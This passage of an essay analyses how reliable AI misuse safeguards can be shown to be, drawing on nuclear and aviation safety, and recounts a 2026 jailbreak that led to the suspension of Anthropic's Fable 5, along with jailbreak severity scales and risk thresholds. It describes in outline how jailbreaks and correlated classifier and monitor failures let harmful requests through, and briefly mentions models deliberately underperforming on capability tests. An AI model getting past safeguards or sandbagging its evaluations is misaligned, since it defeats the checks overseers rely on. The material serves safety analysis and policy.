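Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that p, the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Roughly that rate would keep the chance of a successful attack below 1% over 1,000 attempts. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 474,000 trials to show the same thing.

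The work required depends on what counts as a trial. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work, which is much longer than a typical jailbreak test:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Work at one hour per trial | Work at two weeks per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 person-years | 115 person-years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 person-years | 11,500 person-years |
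| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,500 person-years | 115,000 person-years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 million person-years | 115 million person-years |

A developer can reduce the testing needed by separately estimating how many people who get past the safeguards could complete an attack. If only 1 in 100 could, the developer could tolerate safeguards that fail in 1 attempt in 1,000, and 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough. But the developer would then need good evidence for the 1 in 100 figure, and laboratory trials have so far provided very little.

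Accident records can't replace tests on this scale. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reports that the US has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 had tested the same safety features, which they didn't, they would show only that the chance of an explosion was below about 9% per accident, which is about 90,000 times Walske's limit.

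In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft software system with a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

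Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether fixing bugs along the way would help. They used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. This is a serious problem for penetrate and patch as a source of assurance, because early repairs bring large improvements but the holes that remain are the ones that tests rarely find.

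Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at a wider range of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining this evidence supported stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what real systems needed.

Faster computers have since made longer tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found that it still held, because the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judging of results were correct. The same doubt applies to AI. A developer could have one model send 300,000 harmful requests to another, but a third model would probably have to grade the answers. If the grader didn't recognise unusual but useful advice, the developer would count a failure as a success.

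### Barriers and known physics

Sandia National Laboratories couldn't show through testing that the chance of an accidental detonation was as low as one in a million, so its engineers studied how bomb parts behave in fires and crashes. They found that circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and that impacts could force switches closed. They then designed weapons whose safety depended less on predicting how an accident would unfold.

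The parts that detonate the bomb sit behind barriers that keep out stray electrical energy. The arming signal goes through a "strong link", a mechanical switch that passes it on only if it matches a complex pattern that is extremely unlikely to occur in nature. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently in the safe position. A hot enough fire could eventually destroy the barriers, so designers add a "weak link", a part that the bomb needs to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature. The fire then disables the bomb before it breaches the barriers.

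The engineers need to know that one part fails at a lower temperature than another, which they can measure in a laboratory without knowing how often bombers crash or how long the fuel will burn.

Designers aim for less than one failure in a million accidents by combining two subsystems that each fail at most one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design gets more complex. Designers don't try to show that any single device is that reliable because, as Wolfgang explains, they would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever produce for the weapons themselves.

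The military worried that an extra switch might stop a bomb from working when it was needed, much as biologists worry that a model's safeguards will block their legitimate work. More than 20 years after engineers first recommended the new design, only half the weapons in the US stockpile had it.

Aircraft designers must likewise assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Calculating that the chance of failure is one in a billion isn't enough by itself, because the FAA won't accept the calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

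AI developers can measure how often refusal training has worked, but they have no theory that predicts which new requests will defeat it.

### Safeguards with the same weakness

The FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. By that rule, many of the layers that protect an AI model might count as a single layer. Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring all rely on the text of a conversation, so a request worded innocently enough to get past one may get past the others.

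Software engineers once hoped to get around this problem by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, a system that runs once a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

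John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams can make the same mistakes, perhaps because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

Suppose that an AI model's classifier and monitor each miss one harmful request in 1,000, but that the monitor misses half of the harmful requests the classifier misses. One harmful request in 2,000 then gets past both, 500 times as many as if they failed independently.

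Testing the two safeguards separately wouldn't reveal this overlap. To rule it out, the developer would need about 3,000 requests that had already fooled the classifier, and would have to send about 3 million to collect them, as many as it would need to test both safeguards together. The developer could save time by making thousands of small changes to one successful jailbreak, but the results wouldn't be independent.

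Safeguards that rely on different information are more promising. An identity check screens the customer, and a company that makes DNA screens the order. A novice with a clever jailbreak still has to get past both. But a biologist at a respected university might pass the identity check, ask questions that look like ordinary research, and have a plausible reason to order the DNA. The safeguards would then tend to fail together because of who the attacker is, even though they have nothing technical in common.

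### Attackers don't choose at random

Walske's limits cover detonations caused by faulty components, not deliberate ones. The FAA likewise excludes sabotage from the outside events that manufacturers must consider in this analysis. The engineers' most famous figures therefore apply only when there is no adversary.

The 3/n rule works only if the trials are representative of actual use. Suppose that one in 10 million of the ways to phrase a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards. A developer that tries 300,000 phrasings at random has only a 3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker can instead refine requests that come close and borrow tricks that worked on other models. Once they find a phrasing that works, they can reuse it, so the safeguards will fail more often than once in 10 million harmful requests.

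The developer could instead treat each attacker as a trial. If 300 skilled people each spend a month trying to break the safeguards and none succeeds, fewer than about 1% of similar people would succeed under the same conditions. This is useful evidence, but next year's attackers will have better tools and will have read about this year's jailbreaks. Those attackers may also differ from people who would accept a job testing safeguards.

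Some fields can provide strong assurance even against an adaptive attacker. Someone guessing a random 128-bit encryption key faces the same odds however clever they are, because every possible key is equally likely. A mathematical discovery or a programming error could still defeat the encryption, but cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do and calculate how hard it would be using any known method. To offer similar assurance, AI developers would need an equally exact definition of harmful help.

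### Safety cases for AI misuse

Without such a definition, developers can combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why it believes the platform is safe, and a regulator can question each part of the explanation.

Safety cases work badly when the people preparing them start by assuming the system is safe. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

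*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse in Google DeepMind's approach. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model can't provide dangerous help and so needs no safeguards. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability and argues that tests by simulated attackers show the safeguards are good enough.

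An inability case rests on tests of what the model can do. The developer has to show that the tests cover every important kind of help, that testers got the model's best performance, and that a later tool or technique won't make the model much more useful. It may also have to show that the model didn't deliberately underperform. This case was easiest to make for older models. Anthropic can't make it for Fable 5 because it thinks the model, without safeguards, could significantly help a weapons developer.

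A red-teamed case must account for attackers who adapt. Shah and colleagues would compensate for the testers' limited time by giving them advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system that is easier to attack. They would also keep the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to overlook the same problem. These precautions are sensible, but nobody knows how large an advantage would make up for millions of users and another year of discoveries. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

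The argument outlined in the more detailed example from Clymer and colleagues depends on 11 separate claims all being true. For example, it assumes that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, that the people testing the safeguards are more competent on average than real novices, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a developer were 95% sure of each claim and the claims were independent, it would be only about 57% sure of all 11. One false claim would invalidate the developer's argument, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to a disaster, because other estimates might be cautious enough to make up for it.

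The chance that a safety argument is wrong can matter more than the failure rate it supports. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model who doesn't know which kind it is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Cutting the safer models' risk to 1 in a billion would hardly change that.

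Strigini suggests adding a backup claim that would hold even if the main argument failed. If designers could be certain that even the bad models had no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. For AI, evidence that most novices would still fail with a jailbroken model could back up the evidence about its safeguards. The laboratory trials are therefore useful even to a developer whose model is too capable for a full inability case.

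Safe operation also gradually increases confidence in an airliner, because an unsafe design would be very unlikely to complete thousands of flights without an accident. Months without an incident are much weaker evidence that an AI model is safe, because serious attackers are rare.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers, proposes a family of methods meant to provide stronger evidence than tests can. The methods have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is less than one in a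 million.

Suppose an AI controller runs the pump that fills a water tank. The world model describes how fast water enters and leaves, and how uncertain those rates are. The specification requires the water to stay below two metres. The verifier checks every combination of water level and pump setting that the world model allows, and proves that the controller always turns the pump off in time. An attacker can't defeat the controller with a particular sequence of water levels, because the proof covers every sequence. But if someone drills a hole in the tank or replaces the pump, the world model is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

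For catastrophic misuse, the specification might require that the model never helps a weapons programme, but nobody knows how to write that mathematically. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but an attacker could use it to help a virus escape the immune system. Both may ask the same question and get the same answer, so no rule about the text alone can separate them.

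The world model would have to include the person who asked, their intentions and skills, what else they had read, and what they could do in a laboratory. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, not about the physical world. He thinks the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model precisely enough.

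Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't have to define harm perfectly if it is cautious enough. For instance, a developer could prove that a model never outputs a DNA sequence closely resembling one on a list of dangerous pathogens. This guarantee would be real but narrow. The redesigned proteins that Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used to get past DNA screening programs would also have passed a perfectly verified filter with the same definition of resemblance. The model could also describe a dangerous laboratory technique without mentioning any sequence.

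A broader specification would block more attacks but also more legitimate science. At the extreme, a developer could prove a system safe by making it never answer anyone, but the system would then be useless.

Shah and colleagues considered methods with stronger theoretical guarantees but doubted that these methods would be ready in time. They chose ones that developers could quickly apply to existing models, and accepted that these would be imperfect.

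### What machine-checked proofs can add

Proofs used to take a huge amount of work. In the 2000s, researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with only about 9,000 lines of code. In 2026, AI systems can write long, difficult proofs in a form that a computer checks line by line. People can trust such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

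This makes Anderson's and Schell's old ambition for computer security much more practical. A developer could prove that its servers never send an answer that the classifier has blocked, that a banned account can't reach the model, or that no employee acting alone can copy the model's parameters. Such proofs could remove many of the ordinary software flaws that let attackers bypass a safeguard. A NASA page maintained by Butler argues for this kind of mathematical rigour in life-critical systems because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion.

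But none of these proofs would show that the classifier made the right decision. A famous open problem in mathematics already has a precise statement, so an AI system can prove it without first deciding what it means, but the claim "This answer would help someone make a weapon" has no precise statement. Better proof-writing improves the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' plan, while the specification and the world model remain the main obstacles. AI might help write those too, but people would still have to check that the specification matched what they wanted and that the world model matched how the world works.

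Even for ordinary software, a proof can mislead if it covers the wrong property or rests on a false assumption about the hardware. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without that evidence, it is hard to judge how much confidence a proof deserves.

### Withholding the model or the knowledge

A developer that can't show its safeguards are good enough can decide not to release the model. This prevents misuse through the developer's own service without requiring anyone to predict future jailbreaks. But someone could still steal the model. Shah and colleagues therefore want to limit how many people can access a model's parameters on their own. They also want researchers to work through secure interfaces.

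The guarantee hurts everyone who would have used the model for good purposes, including people developing vaccines. It also lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

Removing only the dangerous knowledge would sacrifice much less of a model's usefulness, if it worked. Developers attempt this through "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Wybitul notes that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without removing it, and that removal tends to damage other abilities. Shah and colleagues say true removal is elusive and warn that it may harm too many beneficial uses to be practical.

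Leaving the knowledge out from the start seems more robust. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. Attempts to teach the models the missing material afterwards largely failed, even with hundreds of millions of words or word fragments. But the models could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. A much more capable model might also work some of it out from ordinary biology, so the developer would still have to make the case that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

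A developer could keep a separate model with the missing knowledge for approved scientists, as Greenblatt proposed. Wybitul agrees that this offers strong protection, because an unapproved user can't extract what their model never learned. He considers it impractical because developers might have to maintain dozens of versions for different subjects. But two versions might be enough if the main concern is a small part of biology.

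Wybitul prefers one model that checks a user's credentials before it answers sensitive questions. He estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, and that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user. Scientists whose questions developers already refuse would clearly gain, since they could get answers by proving who they are. Others would lose some privacy, and researchers in countries without recognised certificates might lose access. The system would also have to recognise sensitive questions, so it wouldn't give the same protection as a model that lacks the knowledge to answer them.

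A developer that finds all this too burdensome can still release the model, but it shouldn't claim a guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers in this position should either admit that they have limited confidence in meeting the requirement or openly adopt a weaker one. They regarded choosing a weaker requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

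## How much safeguard failure developers and governments accept

When a developer can't prove that its safeguards are good enough, it usually still decides for itself whether to release the model to the public. In June 2026 the US government overruled a developer for the first time and forced a leading AI model offline, then allowed it to return less than three weeks later. The government didn't publish the standard it used for either decision.

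### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the US and the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

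The government has published very little about its reasons. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, which cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter contained no details, and officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Most of the public account therefore comes from Anthropic, which had just lost its newest product and had a reason to play down the problem.

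In that account, Amazon researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

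Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Under the terms reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

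### What standard the government applied

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

If the standard was that one narrow bypass is enough to withdraw a model, Anthropic is almost certainly right. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are much worse than narrow bypasses, in every system it had examined. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also points to a proof that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published the same month. The proof establishes that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, but not how long an attacker would need to find a bypass or how much it would help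 them.

But nobody outside the government knows whether that was the standard. Officials may have used a narrower rule, such as withdrawing a model only when someone bypasses its safeguards and the underlying model is unusually dangerous. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Few new models would be that dangerous, so the narrower rule would not affect most releases.

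A short suspension can make sense even if the bypass later turns out to be harmless. On 12 June, officials knew of one hole in the safeguards around a very capable model, and may not have known whether the same method would open larger ones. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting when a mistake might be irreversible and the delay will bring information, as this one did. The argument would have been stronger if the hole had involved pathogens. It involved software flaws that cheaper models could already find, so the government could have run the comparison with those models before the suspension. Anthropic got no time to correct the safeguard, whereas the developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case gets a month.

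The terms for lifting the controls reveal more about how much failure the government tolerates. If the new classifier misses exactly 1 in 100 uses of the reported technique, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that slip through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, which matters more than the 99% block rate. Even so, the government accepted a fix for one known vulnerability and a promise to look for others, an approach known in computer security as "penetrate and patch."

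The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, it is unclear what standard they had failed to meet.

The White House has since announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do, but decided not to release it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). So outsiders can't check whether the next suspension follows the same rule as the last one.

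### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic could describe the June bypass as minor partly because of how it sets its classifiers. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also limits what small jailbreaks can reach, since a user who only just gets past a classifier reaches only the probably harmless material in the margin.

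A wider margin makes the classifier block more harmful questions, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a million biology questions include 100 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful questions and 1,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful questions and 50,000 harmless ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful answer can do. Greenblatt's cybercrime budget allowed $1,000 of damage per harmful query. At that rate, the wider margin prevents $9,000 of damage and is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs the user less than about 18 cents. If each harmful answer did $1 million of expected damage, the wider margin would be worthwhile even if a false alarm cost the user up to $184. A developer therefore has good reason to use a wide margin for pathogens and a narrow one for scam emails.

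Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and the classifier it added after the suspension blocked even more harmless coding and debugging requests. A Resilient Cyber writer researching an article on jailbreaks asked Fable 5 for recent literature on the subject and got the weaker fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Users also gave up some privacy, since Anthropic kept their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

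The company relaxed these measures in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that users would get the 85% cut in biology interventions and that some would also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Business customers got a new arrangement that Anthropic considers equivalent to keeping no data.

We can't tell from figures like these whether a developer has become more tolerant of misuse. In the invented example, 85% fewer false alarms would mean 7,500 instead of 50,000. A better classifier might achieve that while still blocking 99 harmful questions. The old classifier on a looser setting might also achieve it, but would let more harmful questions through. Anthropic credits a more precise classifier for the improvement in biology. It would have to publish both the share of harmful requests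 it misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks to show that its tolerance hadn't changed.

Outside evaluators have started to measure both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. The index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) rewards both, so a model that refused everything would score badly. The index also includes a test of whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques.

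### A severity score for jailbreaks

Anthropic thought the June dispute showed that developers and governments needed a shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The company intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

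Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria. *Capability gain* is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If it takes them no further, scoring stops at CJS-0. *Breadth* is the number of different targets or tasks it works on. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily they could obtain the jailbreak. Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

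The US government shut down a model over the June bypass. If Anthropic's account is right, other models could do the same things, so the bypass added no capability and rates CJS-0 on the company's own scale.

The following comparison scores two invented jailbreaks. In the first, a tester finds an awkward way to make a model reveal one obscure software flaw, and reports the method in confidence. In the second, a skilled group spends months finding a method that gets a model to answer almost any question about pathogens. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so scoring the second case uses it outside its intended purpose.

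| Criterion | Narrow cyber bypass | Universal biological jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Moderate, if no existing tool finds the flaw | Highest, if the answers are as good as an expert's |
| Breadth | Zero, because it works on a single flaw | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, because it takes skilled prompting and many tries | High, if it works the first time |
| Discoverability | Zero, because the tester kept it confidential | Zero, because it took months of specialist work |

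The biological jailbreak scores much higher overall, but it loses points for being hard to find. That deduction makes sense in cybersecurity, where a secret technique reaches fewer criminals, but one capable group may be enough to cause great harm with a pathogen. Ease of weaponization is also a poor measure of biological risk, because it measures skill with AI models, while the hardest part of a biological attack is the laboratory work.

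If the group posted its method online, the jailbreak would probably rate CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives the same rating to a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive cyber tasks. Companies could recover from most of the attacks this prompt would enable. The scale has no higher level for irreversible harm.

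### The missing term

Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the loss from each success. Because the levels of the scale rise exponentially, adding scores works roughly like multiplying these quantities. Discoverability partly represents the number of attempts, and the other three criteria mostly represent the attacker's chance of success and how often they can repeat it. None of the four criteria represents the loss from a single success.

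Suppose two jailbreaks each create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack. One attack would do $100 million of damage that companies could repair, and the other would kill 2.5 million people. The expected losses are $100,000 and 2,500 lives, but the jailbreaks could easily get the same score.

The scale partly accounts for consequences. The highest score for capability gain requires severe consequences if someone misuses the output, and reviewers can raise the level when a single output is bad enough or when the developer can't fix the jailbreak quickly. But someone scoring biological misuse also needs to ask whether anyone can repair the harm itself.

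Anthropic's plan for responding to jailbreaks has the same gap. The company promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using "to actively cause a devastating impact on critical power grids or banking systems". Engineers can restart a power grid, but if someone had already used a jailbreak to cause similar devastation with a biological weapon, fixing the jailbreak would not save the people already infected.

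Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes reversible from irreversible catastrophes caused by misaligned AI systems operating inside the company, and argues separately that Anthropic is likely to prevent each kind. A similar distinction would help with misuse. The simplest version would treat every universal biological jailbreak as critical, no matter how few people knew about it.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the score leaves out what the model can reach and what would happen next, even though the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws and inspired Anthropic's scale, has a similar weakness. The US cybersecurity agency recently stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal departments,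 partly because the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It would prefer an independent body to run the scale, and suggests a competing project of which the newsletter's author is a founding member.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a later rating system, proposed in November 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. The system is also modelled on CVSS and covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, again with no heading for reversibility.

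A score is useful only if people report what they find. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, although it doesn't pay for these reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel's openness but calls for Anthropic to create an equivalent for biological and other weapons. It adds that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Reporting is therefore easiest for cyber misuse, the kind that society can best recover from.

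### How developers state their tolerance

A developer could state its tolerance in advance as a number. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls this a risk threshold, a level of unacceptable risk expressed as, for example, a likelihood or a severity. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which identify model capabilities that would be dangerous without safeguards. These thresholds set when a developer needs safeguards, but not how often those safeguards may fail.

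METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and describes their purpose as keeping risks at "an acceptable level". How much risk the policies allow therefore depends on who defines "acceptable".

OpenAI comes closest to quantifying the risk it accepts. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, for instance by helping novices make known biological weapons. OpenAI may release that model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't define "sufficiently" as a probability. The company's leadership makes the decision, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight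 from a board committee.

OpenAI rates a model's capability "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm. In cybersecurity, this includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't yet worked out which safeguards would be enough, and it said it would halt further development of such a model until it had.

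OpenAI has since rated its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models Critical for cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute said its own tests supported the rating. Both models are available to the public, so OpenAI evidently now considers some set of safeguards good enough for a Critical model. The rating therefore requires stronger protection but doesn't prohibit release.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It now describes risk in regular reports, mostly in words. In August it raised its rating for the risk of AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). These labels don't show whether the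 risk rose from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines its thresholds in words rather than numbers. A model reaches the first threshold for biological and similar weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale". Before a general release, the developers write a safety case for each threshold the model has reached, and a governance body within Google decides whether each case is adequate.

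The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that company frameworks have "weak teeth". They sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The institute rates Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and credits it with committing to outside audits.

Developers understandably don't promise a one in a million chance of catastrophe, since no feasible test could confirm it, but they could set limits on things they can measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and publishes the chance that a model's safeguards against biological misuse break within one attempt. A developer could promise not to release a model that fails such a test more than 1% of the time. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had kept its promise, although the test wouldn't measure how many people might die.

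A developer can also avoid defining acceptable risk by comparing its model with others. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that its safeguards made the risks comparable to those of models already in use. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks also includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Comparisons are much easier than absolute estimates, and they are fair if the existing models are safe enough. But if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk can grow 2.6-fold over ten releases without anyone deciding to accept that increase.

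### What the laws require

Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who follow it must define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their own estimates. This margin is different from Anthropic's margin for classifiers. Developers are expected to estimate probability and severity, but they can express these estimates in words.

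In Europe, the developer first decides how much safeguard failure to accept, but the European Commission may overrule it. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The US reached a similar result in June by using export controls in a new way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve specified dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, but they choose their own thresholds, and the law doesn't forbid them to release a risky model. The maximum fine is $1 million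 per violation.

In June 2025, New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, a bill stricter than California's law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

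| Rule | Number | Words for the tolerated risk | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic's 2026 risk reports | None for the overall risk | "Very low", "low" | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | An adequate safety case | A body within Google |
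| EU Code of Practice | None | "Acceptable" | The developer, though the Commission can step in |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | The developer |

Every number in the table sets how large a disaster has to be before the rule applies, and none limits its probability. A developer could comply with SB 53 while believing that its model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing 51 deaths, or 51 million, provided it followed its own published framework. The engineers who built nuclear weapons had to meet a limit of one in a million per accident, but AI developers have no equivalent limit.

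Companies currently decide when a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But the industry group's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) accepts that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public debate.

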